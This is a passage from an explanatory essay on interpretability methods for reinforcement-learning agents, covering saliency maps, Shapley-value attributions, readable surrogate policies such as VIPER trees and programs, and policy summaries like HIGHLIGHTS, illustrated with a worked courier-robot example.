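| Puzzles solved | 56.7% | 72.4% | 40.8% | 24.6% |
| Average time | 77.5 s | 67.0 s | 71.0 s | 102.3 s |

Players did worse with two of the three maps than with no map, so a plausible-looking explanation can evidently do harm. The students' survey on Breakout did not reveal this risk. The result for SARFA is good, but each puzzle had one correct move and the map highlighted the pieces behind the engine's move, so it also worked as a hint. The study shows that SARFA picks out pieces that matter to a human solver. In a second test, three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their markings most closely. Both results show agreement with people, which is different from faithfulness to the engine.

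### A highlighted patch of ice

Suppose the courier robot has a camera and a network that outputs 5.0 for the left road and 4.6 for the right, as before. If the ice is blurred until the network no longer detects it, the output for the left road rises to 7.0 because it no longer includes the expected damage. The output for the right road stays at 4.6. The squared-difference formula gives the ice a score of ½ × 2² = 2.0, so the map shows a bright patch on the left road.

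A second robot has learned to prefer icy roads, perhaps because the icy roads in its training were short. Blurring the ice lowers its estimate for the left road from 5.0 to 3.0. Because the score squares the change, it doesn't show whether the estimate rose or fell. The score is again 2.0 and the patch is equally bright, even though the first robot avoids ice and the second prefers it.

A third robot differs from the first only in its discount factor, which is 0.9. It values the left road at 6.0 with the ice and 8.0 without it, so the ice again scores 2.0. But it values the right road at 6.2, so it turns right. The same bright patch can therefore appear for robots that make opposite decisions.

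SARFA does keep the sign of the change, but it highlights only features that support the chosen action, with a saliency between 0 and 1. Hiding the ice raises the first robot's share for turning left from 60% to 92%, so Δp is negative and the ice would not be highlighted. It would be highlighted for the second robot, which turns left because it likes ice (a saliency of 0.60), and almost as strongly for the third, which turns right to avoid it (0.58). A customer who asks why the first robot risked the ice would get a map that shows the reasons for turning left but omits the ice.

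In all of these cases, the customer cannot find out what the robot expects to happen. The Q-value combines the delivery one step later, the possible damage and the penalty for the move into a single number, and the map shows only which parts of the picture that number is sensitive to.

### Turning claims about maps into experiments

Researchers had meanwhile been filling these gaps with mostly untested explanations. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods. In 11 of them, they found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. All 46 treated a bright region as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour, but only three came with an experiment to test the explanation. Some could hardly be tested, such as the remark by Zahavy and colleagues that their Seaquest agent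 had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues proposed a standard form for such claims: a certain thing is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. A researcher can then change the game in a way that lets them derive a prediction from the claim. The team made these changes in Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets a researcher move any object or alter the score and then draws a proper screen. Blurring pixels would not work, because it produces screens that the game could never display and leaves the underlying situation unchanged. The team tested three claims on agents for Breakout and for Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man.

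The first claim was that a Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels, because saliency maps highlight a half-finished tunnel. If so, they should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere in the wall. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel's saliency increased when it moved right and decreased when it moved left. The pattern also didn't carry over when they mirrored the bricks, the ball and the paddle, so whatever the agent had learned was tied to a location.

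The second claim was about the score display in Amidar, which was often as salient as the player's figure, possibly because the agent used the score to track its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score at one value, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how many points the agent collected, typically because it died early, and the two that scrambled the order of the scores did the most harm. The display therefore influenced the agent, but its saliency followed almost the same curve in every condition, and changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27 for object-based maps). The maps could not have been used to predict which change would hurt the agent.

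The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient when they come close, because the agent has learned to avoid them. In ordinary play, the blur-based maps showed a weak correlation between distance and saliency, from −0.19 to −0.32 across the five enemies. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions directly, one enemy still showed a slight effect (−0.13), and the other four showed no statistically significant effect. Distance and saliency had presumably varied together in ordinary play for some other reason.

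Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them. This is a fair reading, although the Breakout result is weaker evidence against the maps than it may seem. If the agent only ever dug on one side, it may never have learned a general concept of a tunnel, and a map that changes when the tunnel moves would then be accurate. The mistake would be the human inference from "this region is bright" to "the agent has the concept of a tunnel". The Amidar score is stronger evidence against the maps, because the agent's behaviour changed while the map stayed the same.

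### Do the maps depend on the network?

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tested whether the maps are faithful to the network. It compared five methods on DQN agents for four games, using 1,000 states from each game. These were the blur method, SARFA, the general-purpose methods RISE and LIME, and occlusion, which covers one patch at a time with a plain colour.

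One test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A faithful map should change drastically, because this removes what the network has learned about the game. Most maps did. The blur method's map changed comparatively little when the output layer was randomised, even though that layer most directly affects the choice of action. Huber and colleagues traced this to the method's formula, which sums the changes over all actions. The problem largely disappeared when they used the change for the chosen action only, whereas replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. This supports the criticism that Puri and colleagues had made with their chess position.

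The other test starts from a fully obscured screen and uncovers it in steps of 84 pixels, beginning with those that the map ranks as most important. If the ranking is right, the network's output should recover quickly, and the area under the curve should be large. There are two outputs to watch. One is the Q-value. The other is the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the state's general value. Suppose a sign at the courier robot's junction promised an extra point for the next move, whichever road the robot takes. The sign would raise the Q-values of both roads equally, so it would matter for the first output and not for the second. Huber and colleagues also obscured the screen in two ways, with black and with random noise. The results for Pac-Man were:

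| Output and type of cover | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Q-value, noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

When black was used to hide parts of the input, SARFA was best at finding what matters for the choice of action, and occlusion was best at finding what matters for the overall value. When noise was used instead, both did worse than a map of random numbers, because both had used black patches to make their maps. When Huber and colleagues switched SARFA to noise, it did well under noise (1.12 for the advantage in Pac-Man) but fell to about the level of a random map under black. A saliency map therefore shows how sensitive the agent is to one particular way of hiding the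 input. The results also varied so much between states that small differences in the table mean little. Huber and colleagues cite evidence that saliency maps alone may not suit end users, and researchers have since used the maps as parts of larger explanations, such as alongside summaries of an agent's behaviour.

### What a feature is worth to the agent

A more constructive response was to define exactly what a feature's importance means. Many researchers turned to the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. If the players join one at a time, a player's Shapley value is the average amount the result improves when that player joins, taken over all possible orders of joining. In a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 seats, any two parties have a majority and no party has one alone, so each gets a value of one third.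 The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, including that the shares add up to the whole result and that a player who never changes the result gets nothing.

Shapley values explain a network by treating its input features as the players and its output as the result. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, found that earlier researchers had applied this method to an agent's policy or value function without asking what the numbers meant. Their simplest counterexample is a small grid in which the best move from every square is north, so the agent can act well without knowing its position. The squares in the lower row are worth 8 and those in the upper row 9. Learning that the agent is in the lower row therefore changes the forecast of its return from 8.5 to 8, and the row receives a Shapley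 value of −0.5. This number explains the forecast but is unrelated to how well the agent acts.

Applying Shapley values to the policy has the opposite weakness. Beechey and colleagues describe an agent at a junction where left and right are equally good. The agent turns left if it sees a road sign, so the sign correctly gets a large share of the credit for the turn, but the sign doesn't help the agent succeed.

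Their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), adds a way to measure that contribution. It hides some features in the state of interest and lets the agent act on what is left:

π_C(a | s) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) π(a | s′)

C is the set of features that remain visible. The agent's probability of taking each action is averaged across all states s′ that match s in those features, weighted by how often it visits them. SVERL then calculates the return the agent actually earns by acting this way. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) extended this into a single account of behaviour (what the agent does), outcomes (what it earns) and predictions (what it, or an observer, expects it to earn).

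The three can diverge at the courier's junction. Suppose the robot meets light ice (a 20% chance of damage) and heavy ice (30%) equally often, and nothing else varies. With light ice it goes left for 5.0. With heavy ice the left road is worth 4.0, so it goes right for 4.6. If it can't see how heavy the ice is, it goes left half the time. The thickness of the ice then gets these contributions:

| | Light ice | Heavy ice |
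|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the road it takes | 0.5 → 1.0 (+0.5) | 0.5 → 1.0 (+0.5) |
| Outcome: return it earns | 4.8 → 5.0 (+0.2) | 4.3 → 4.6 (+0.3) |
| Prediction: return it expects | 4.8 → 5.0 (+0.2) | 4.8 → 4.6 (−0.2) |

At the junction with heavy ice, seeing the ice makes the forecast worse but improves the result. A saliency map would show a bright patch in all of these cases, whereas the Shapley values have a sign and a unit. The outcome row shows what the ice sensor is worth, which a fleet manager might want to know. The Shapley values still don't separate the risk of damage from the delay.

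In the 2023 experiments, Beechey and colleagues also used SVERL to find effects they hadn't expected. In a taxi simulation, knowing the passenger's destination before the pick-up lowered performance, because an agent that sees the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to drive straight to the destination with an empty car. The researchers calculated these results exactly but didn't test them on users. They warn, much as Atrey and colleagues had, that any hypothesis about why a feature contributes what it does needs its own test.

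The main obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation covers every subset of features and averages over all states, so each additional feature doubles the work. The largest domain in the 2023 experiments was a Minesweeper board with 16 squares and about 175,000 states. An Atari frame has thousands of pixels, and a list of contributions from single pixels would be unreadable even if someone could compute it. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, address the computational problem with FastSVERL, which trains further neural networks to estimate the Shapley values for all states at once and to keep them up to date as the agent learns. They prove that the estimates for behaviour are exact if these networks are flexible enough and their training reaches the best possible solution. Training in practice is not guaranteed to reach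 that solution, so a user would have to check the faithfulness of a second set of networks as well as the agent's own.

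## The second generation: policies written in a form people can read

Saliency maps show what a network reacts to but leave the network in place. Other researchers at the time believed that people can understand an agent only if they can read its policy, so they tried to replace the network with a decision tree or a short program. Because a network is far easier to train, they first trained one on the task and then trained a readable policy, called a surrogate policy, to imitate it.

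A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests. For the courier robot, the first test might be "is the left road icy?" Each answer leads to another test or to an action. The tests and the actions at the ends are the tree's nodes, so a tree with one test and two actions has three nodes.

### VIPER, a tree that imitates a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, the best-known method of this kind. The obvious way to imitate a network is to record it at work and fit a tree to the recording. This goes wrong as soon as the tree makes a mistake. A courier tree that takes one wrong turn ends up in a street the network never enters, and it has no examples of what to do there. VIPER borrows the remedy from an older imitation algorithm, DAgger:

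1. Let the network act, and record each state with the action it takes.
2. Fit a tree to the recorded pairs.
3. Let the tree act. For every state it reaches, record what the network would have done there, and add this to the data.
4. Fit a new tree to all the data, and go back to step 3.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

DAgger in its basic form treats every disagreement with the network as equally bad. VIPER uses the network's Q-values to estimate what a disagreement would cost, and gives each state the weight

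w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the value of the state if the network chooses the action, and min Q(s, a) is the Q-value of the worst action available. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new sample from the data, selecting states with probability proportional to their weights. Bastani and colleagues define the values for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, but the subtraction works the same way for the courier robot.

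At the icy junction, the weight is 5.0 − 4.6 = 0.4. Suppose that at another junction the left road is dry and reaches the door in one move, for a Q-value of 7.0, while the right road ends in a river. Driving into the river means certain damage and no delivery, for a Q-value of −11. The weight at this junction is 7.0 − (−11) = 18, so if the robot visits both junctions equally often, the river junction appears 45 times as often in the sample. A tree limited to a few tests will learn to avoid the river but may well take the wrong road at the icy junction, where the mistake lowers the Q-value by 0.4.

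With two actions, the weight is exactly the value lost by choosing the wrong one, but with more, it is the value lost by choosing the worst one, which the tree may be unlikely to choose. If the icy junction also had a track into the river, its weight would rise from 0.4 to 16, even if the tree only confused the two roads. Third-generation researchers used similar gaps between Q-values to choose which moments of an agent's behaviour to show people.

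The weighting has some theory behind it. Bastani and colleagues speak of critical states, in which one wrong action forfeits all later reward. For tasks with such states, the earlier guarantee for DAgger allowed a loss that grows with the square of the number of steps. With the weights, the loss grows only in proportion to the number of steps, provided the imitator is accurate in the critical states. But the proof needs a training objective that decision trees don't have, so for trees VIPER is a heuristic and the case for it rests on experiments:

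| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the maximum. On Atari Pong, DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same perfect score. VIPER's advantage in tree size may depend on the set-up, though. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on Pong with a different type of tree and found that trees of equal size did about equally well with and without VIPER's weights. VIPER became popular, and *MAVIPER* (2022) extended it to several agents acting together.

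### What the proofs cover

Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted policies that software can verify, and readability was a secondary aim. Verification proves that a statement holds for every state in some range, whereas testing checks a limited number of states. Verification is very slow for neural networks but fast for decision trees, because each path through a tree is a short list of inequalities.

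In toy Pong, the paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The 31-node tree had a perfect record over 50 games, but the verifier found a losing case. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Adding one test at the top of the tree fixed the problem, as did lengthening the paddle slightly. The researchers then proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and moves with at least a minimum vertical speed.

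The other proofs were narrower. For cart-pole, the researchers proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps of a 200-step task, using a linear approximation of the physics. They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole returns to the upright position, but neither the tree nor its network was stable, despite their perfect scores. So they trained another tree on a classical controller and proved it stable close to the upright position, again using approximate physics. Atari Pong has no written model, so they proved only that small changes in the input don't alter the tree's action at five randomly chosen states. Each of these proofs took under three seconds. For a comparable network, a specialised verifier took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

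### Programs for a racing car

A tree can only compare numbers with thresholds, while a program can also do arithmetic and use past readings, which suits tasks such as steering. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained programs to drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS.

There are too many possible programs to search without guidance, so a person writes a sketch that fixes the general form of the program and leaves gaps for the search to fill. The racing sketch allowed if-then conditions that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula that sets a control from the current error, the sum of recent errors and how fast the error is changing. The search had to find the conditions, the sensors to use and the constants.

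The search also had a trained neural network to imitate. Reward is a poor guide for this kind of search because a small change to a program can turn a good lap into a crash. Instead, the search looks for the program whose commands are closest to the network's in a set of recorded situations. It then drives a lap with that program, adds the new situations and the network's commands for them to the set, and repeats until the reward stops improving. Without the network, the best program took over twice as long per lap on the easier track, and on the harder track, within twelve hours the search found no program that could finish the race. Without the sketch, the search failed on both tracks.

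One of the resulting programs controls the accelerator using two of the 29 sensors. The target engine speed is 0.44 on the simulator's scale when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. A reader can easily see that the car slows down a little when it drifts off centre, but nothing in the program explains why the formula multiplies the change in engine speed by 48.79.

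| | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time, easier training track | 0:54 | 1:02 |
| Lap time, harder training track | 1:50 | 2:39 |
| Four tracks not used in training | Crashed on all four | Finished all four |
| Distance before crashing on the easier track, with two sensors failing half the time | 21 m | 1,976 m |

The program was 13% slower on one track and 45% slower on the other, but it steered more smoothly and worked in conditions where the network failed. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the sketch, which rules out erratic driving. This is plausible, but it means part of the robustness came from the engineers who chose PID controllers. The sensor test also covered only the two sensors the program depends on, which if anything favoured the network. The racing task has remained in use, for example in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*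 (2025).

### Policies as graphs, and trees without a teacher

Trees and programs show how an agent picks its next action, but not where its actions lead. Topin and Veloso addressed this with the abstract policy graph in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, labelled with the action it takes there. Each arrow between nodes gives the probability of moving from one group to another. A fleet manager could follow the arrows to see what the courier robot is likely to do over its next five moves.

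To build the graph, the method sorts recorded steps by the action taken and then splits the groups. Every feature has to be binary, such as "the road is icy". A feature's importance within a group is

I = (v₀ − v₁) · √(p₀ · p₁)

Here v₀ and v₁ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are their shares of the group. Suppose the robot turns left equally often onto a dry road worth 7.0 and an icy road worth 5.0. The importance of ice is then 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0. The method splits the group on its most important feature and continues splitting until no feature's importance exceeds a set threshold.

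Topin and Veloso tested this on a simulated workshop in which some items require others as parts. The graphs grew more slowly than the number of items and stayed small even as the number of states rose from 32 to over a billion. A graph built from only 10% of the states still showed correctly whether a feature mattered in over 93% of cases. Its predictions of later actions were correct when the workshop was deterministic, but became gradually less accurate with each step when it was random. The policies came from an exact solver rather than a deep network, and Topin and Veloso had announced a user study but not yet reported one. The grouping also assumes that states of similar value lead to similar behaviour, which can fail when a safe long route and a risky short one have the same value.

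A readable policy can also be learned more directly, without a teacher, so that there is no original for it to misrepresent. This is difficult because trees can't be improved by the small adjustments that train a network. Bastani and colleagues tried an earlier method, fitted Q iteration, which keeps retraining a tree as the agent gains experience. After 200,000 attempts at cart-pole, it scored 104.3 out of 200, although a three-node tree can solve the task perfectly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) returned to direct optimisation, on the grounds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

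### When a tree stops being readable

VIPER's tree for Atari Pong has 769 nodes: 384 tests and 385 actions. Kohler and colleagues don't count such trees as interpretable, because people can't work through them. This seems too harsh for single decisions. Bastani and colleagues limited their Pong trees to a depth of 16, so anyone who wants to know why the paddle moved up has at most 16 comparisons to check. But the tree hardly explains the policy as a whole, since nobody could keep 384 tests in mind and predict how the agent will play. The half-cheetah tree, which is more than twelve times the size, is even harder to understand as a whole. A person who mainly wants to understand Pong might prefer a smaller VIPER tree with 127 nodes, which scores 20 instead of 21.

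The kind of test a tree can use matters as well as the number of tests. An ordinary tree compares one variable at a time with a fixed threshold. In Pong, the right move depends on whether the ball is above or below the paddle, and a tree that can test only the height of each needs many thresholds to express this. Kohler and colleagues' method, INTERPRETER, also allows tests on the difference between two variables, and turns the finished tree into a Python program. On the Atari games, ordinary trees scored far below the networks even with many nodes. With the additional tests and 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the networks on six of eight games.

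Programs of this size are short enough to edit. Zahavy and colleagues' network hadn't learned the value of divers in Seaquest. Kohler and colleagues point out that the game's score rewards killing enemies rather than saving each diver, and their own 32-node program picked divers up but didn't bring them back to the surface. They made a repair that no saliency map allows, adding one line at the top of the program that sends the submarine up when it has a diver. The share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. In a survey, 19 machine learning practitioners also rated the Pong program easier to interpret than the output of three rival methods. However, these were specialists giving their opinion of one simple game, and they didn't have to predict what the program would do.

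User studies are expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, looked for a way to measure interpretability without human participants. They distilled networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, linear formulas and very small neural networks, and rewrote them all as plain Python with every calculation spelled out. They used the time each program takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program. Trees ran faster than networks because each decision follows only one path through the tree, but small networks could take up fewer bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters.

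This fits the distinction between following one decision and knowing the whole policy, and it agrees with earlier user studies in which people found trees easier than equations. But a byte count ignores meaning, so it is the same for a program with helpful variable names as for one with meaningless names of equal length.

### Whose behaviour does the tree explain?

If the network stays in service and the tree only explains it, the tree has to be faithful to the network. An equal score is weak evidence of this, because two policies can earn the same reward by taking different actions. VIPER's weights even make disagreement more likely where the stakes are low. At the icy junction, the network turns left and the tree may turn right, for a loss of 0.4. A customer is most likely to ask for a reason in close decisions like this one, where the tree might justify an action the robot didn't take.

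In toy Pong, the verifier found a position from which the tree loses. The original network did not lose from that position, although Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had other faults. Neither a fault found in the tree nor a property proved about it is therefore certain to apply to the network.

A surrogate can also match the network's every action and still misrepresent the cause. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights have a correlation of 99.9%. INTERPRETER's program used the opponent's height in one of its six tests. The network may rely on that height too, or the tree-fitting algorithm may have picked one of two nearly identical variables. The program doesn't show which is true, so a researcher would have to change the game and watch the network, as Atrey and colleagues did for saliency maps. Kohler and colleagues tested their own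 program in a version of Pong where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, and its performance dropped. Replacing the opponent's height with the ball's prevented the drop without lowering performance in the normal game.

All of this matters less if the tree replaces the network, because the tree is then the agent and the explanation is intrinsic. Whether anyone would accept the replacement depends on how much worse the tree performs.

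### Does readability cost performance?

Many researchers assume that making a policy readable worsens its performance. The racing program and the half-cheetah tree support this assumption, as does INTERPRETER's failure to control two other simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper. In the 2025 comparison by Kohler and colleagues, none of the simpler policies could solve Seaquest, which has 180 input variables, though some fairly readable ones solved Pong, which has 20. The number of input variables was also the best predictor of how slow a good policy would be to run.

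However, trees matched their teacher networks on Pong and cart-pole, and INTERPRETER programs with as few as 16 nodes beat theirs on simple control tasks and three Atari games. In the 2025 comparison, policies for Lunar Lander could be simplified up to a point without performing worse, and on Pong only the simpler imitators succeeded. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity keeps a policy from overfitting its training data. But the large teacher network could also play Pong, so this result concerns what is easy to learn by imitation and doesn't show that complex policies play worse. No type of policy was best on every task. The best compromise was a small network on Lunar Lander and a tree on Pong.

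The cart-pole results suggest that the dispute confuses whether a good readable policy exists with whether a training method can find it. A three-node tree can balance the pole perfectly, but the method that learned trees directly reached only about half the maximum score. For tasks like this, the trade-off comes from the training method and might disappear with a better one. It is less clear whether a good short policy exists for Seaquest.

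These comparisons also favour readable policies because almost all of the trees and programs received named variables, such as the position of the ball, while many of the networks had to work from pixels. For its Atari games, INTERPRETER used software that reads the positions of objects from the console's memory. A courier robot with a camera has no such source, so it would need a separate network to recognise ice. The readable policy would then explain how the robot responds to ice, but not why the network detected it.

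### Programs written by language models

Recent work addresses the search problem with large language models, which can write code without a hand-made sketch. The method in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pool of 16 programs, each with a short description of its strategy. In every round, the language model receives some of the better programs, along with images of how they behaved, and writes a new version that is meant to correct a visible fault or try a different strategy. The simulator scores the new program, and the method keeps the best 16. On Car Racing, the harder task, the search scored 96.4 on test tracks with the images and 79.3 without them.

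They compared the programs with PPO, a standard method for training neural networks, and allowed both the same number of attempts in the simulator:

| Average test score | Starting program | Evolved programs | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 0.653 | 0.819 | 0.846 |
| Car Racing | 17.6 | 96.4 | 94.5 |

On these two tasks, readable policies lost little or no performance. The input in Car Racing is also a picture of 96 by 96 pixels instead of named variables, so the result partly answers the objection about input. The comparison leaves out the computation inside the language model and what the model had already learned about landing craft and racing cars in training. This prior knowledge may help a great deal on famous test problems and much less on a company's own delivery routes. The choice of model also affected the results. Without a starting program, GPT-4o-mini scored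 0.667 on the Lunar Lander training tasks, while the newer GPT-5-mini scored 1.013. A score above 1 means every landing succeeded.

Hu and colleagues asked 20 graduate students with a computer science background to read the programs. The students reported that they could understand them and found the comments in the code particularly helpful. The code is faithful by definition because it controls the car, but the comments could be false without affecting a program's score, since the simulator ignores them.

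## The third generation: showing people how an agent behaves

A manager choosing between two courier robots, or a passenger who may have to take the wheel of a self-driving car, mainly needs to know what the agent will do. A saliency map doesn't show this, and people can work it out from a tree with 384 tests only in principle. Wang and colleagues had already measured whether explanations helped people work with a robot, but their robot had a known model. Around 2018, other researchers began to study the same question for learned policies. They judged an explanation by whether it helped someone choose, predict or supervise an agent, and most of them used recorded examples of the agent's behavior as explanations.

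Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, presented this as a new challenge for the field. Someone watching a self-driving car may sit through an hour of traffic and give up before anything informative happens. A policy summary is a small selection of situations or clips, chosen to convey how the agent behaves overall. Sports scouts make similar videos of players, although those tend to leave out the failures.

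### Choosing five clips

The best-known method comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. It treats a state as important if a wrong action there would be costly:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the same number as VIPER's weight. VIPER used it to decide what a tree should learn, and HIGHLIGHTS uses it to decide what a person should see:

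1. Let the agent play, and keep the latest 40 states in memory.
2. Calculate the importance of each new state.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, or if the new state is more important than the least important one in the summary, start a new clip and drop the old one if necessary.
4. Record ten more states, so that the clip shows the lead-up to the important state and what came of it.
5. Wait until 50 states have passed before considering another clip, to avoid overlaps.
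6. Stop after 50 games.

The five most important moments may all look alike. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. This lets a less important but unusual moment stay in the summary.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man agents. They had trained the agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. The two experiments had 40 and 48 participants. The table gives odds ratios, which compare the number of right choices per wrong one. An odds ratio of 2.38 is equivalent to a rise from 50% correct to about 70%.

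| Comparison | Experiment | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against the agent's first five clips | First | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | First | 2.38 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | Second | 3.06 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | Second | 5.15 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents only | Second | 4.2 |

The first five clips did so badly partly because the best agent took more risks early in the game, and some participants rated it lower for that.

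People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the second experiment, participants chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary believe they have seen enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

### Important to the agent, or to the customer

As with VIPER's weights, the courier's icy junction scores only 0.4, while the junction with the river scores 18. A five-clip summary could show only river junctions, and a customer worried about ice would never see the robot drive on it.

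The formula measures how much the choice matters, not how dangerous the situation is. If the left road had no ice, it would be worth 7.0 and the importance would be 2.4. As the chance of damage rises, the importance falls, reaching zero at 24%, where the two roads are worth the same. Beyond that it rises again. HIGHLIGHTS is therefore least likely to show the junctions where speed and safety are most closely balanced, and these may well be the ones where a customer would disagree with the robot. The 0.4 also depends on the engineers' decision to deduct 10 points for damage, and someone sending a vase might choose another figure.

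Amir and Amir acknowledge a related weakness. The Q-values are the agent's own, so a badly trained agent may fail to identify the states that people would consider important. A robot that hasn't learned that the river is dangerous could give both roads similar values, and the summary would then omit the clip of it driving into the water.

The number of actions matters too. Other researchers replaced the lowest Q-value in the formula. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtracted the average of all Q-values from the highest. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, subtracted the second-highest. Their Pac-Man agents had nine actions, some of them nearly interchangeable, such as "left" and "up-left". Two of the three agents largely neglected certain actions in training, so the lowest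 Q-value could be an arbitrary number. For the courier robot, the three formulas give:

| Junction and Q-values | Highest − lowest | Highest − average | Highest − second-highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy road or dry road (5.0, 4.6) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus a track into the river (5.0, 4.6, −11) | 16 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Dry road or river (7.0, −11) | 18 | 9 | 18 |

The extra track inflates the first two measures, as it inflated VIPER's weight. It does not inflate the third, but none of the three identifies the ice.

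### When to take over

Huang and colleagues wanted to help people decide whether to use an agent and when to take control from it. They call a state critical if only a few of the possible actions lead to a good outcome. Besides the formula based on Q-values, they offer one that counts a state as critical if the policy's entropy there, meaning how evenly it spreads probability over the actions, is below a threshold. This second formula makes sense only for agents that act decisively when it matters and randomly when it doesn't, so they used a training method that rewards randomness as well as success.

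They reason that a person who has seen and approved the agent's critical states can leave it alone in similar situations. If she then meets a situation that seems critical to her but is unlike any she saw, she should take over.

In a first study, 72 people looked at hand-picked critical states from Pong. When the set included a wrong action, people trusted the agent significantly less. When a critical state was missing, or when the set contained one that wasn't critical, their trust hardly changed. This is a problem for the reasoning above, which depends on people noticing gaps. Almost half of those who had seen only correct critical states still wanted to take over in a situation the agent could handle.

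In the main study, 60 people judged two neural networks that steered a car on a simulated highway. The networks crashed about equally often (once per 700 and once per 640 time steps), but the second failed in some simple situations that the first could manage. The researchers recorded 10,000 steps of each, sorted the most critical tenth into ten clusters and showed some participants the most critical state from each cluster. Others saw a one-minute drive or random states. Only the participants who had seen critical states took control significantly more often from the second network than from the first. They also tended to rate the second network as less trustworthy, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

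They also took over less often from both networks than the other groups did. Huang and colleagues count the added trust as a benefit. It probably is for the better network, but the worse one failed in two of the nine test situations, and trusting it more there would be a mistake. Huang and colleagues concede that the method demands a lot of the user, who has to know the task and work out what else the robot treats as critical. At the courier's junction, the customer would have to infer from the lack of ice in the summary that the robot gives ice little weight.

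### How people fill in the rest

Any summary leaves out nearly all of the policy, so viewers have to generalise from a few examples. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) asked how viewers generalise, and whether a summary works better when it suits their method. They considered two methods. A viewer may imitate, expecting the agent to do what it did in similar states, or may infer what the agent is rewarded for and predict its actions from that. Someone who has watched the courier robot cross the ice and generalises by imitation would expect it to cross the next icy road as well. Someone who infers rewards might decide that the robot crossed the ice only to save time, and expect it to avoid ice when another route is just as fast.

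Each model of the viewer calls for different examples. For imitation, Lage and colleagues selected states that help predict the actions in as many other states as possible. For reward inference, they selected short sequences that rule out as many wrong reward functions as possible. In simulations, a program generally reconstructed the policy best from a summary made for the method it used.

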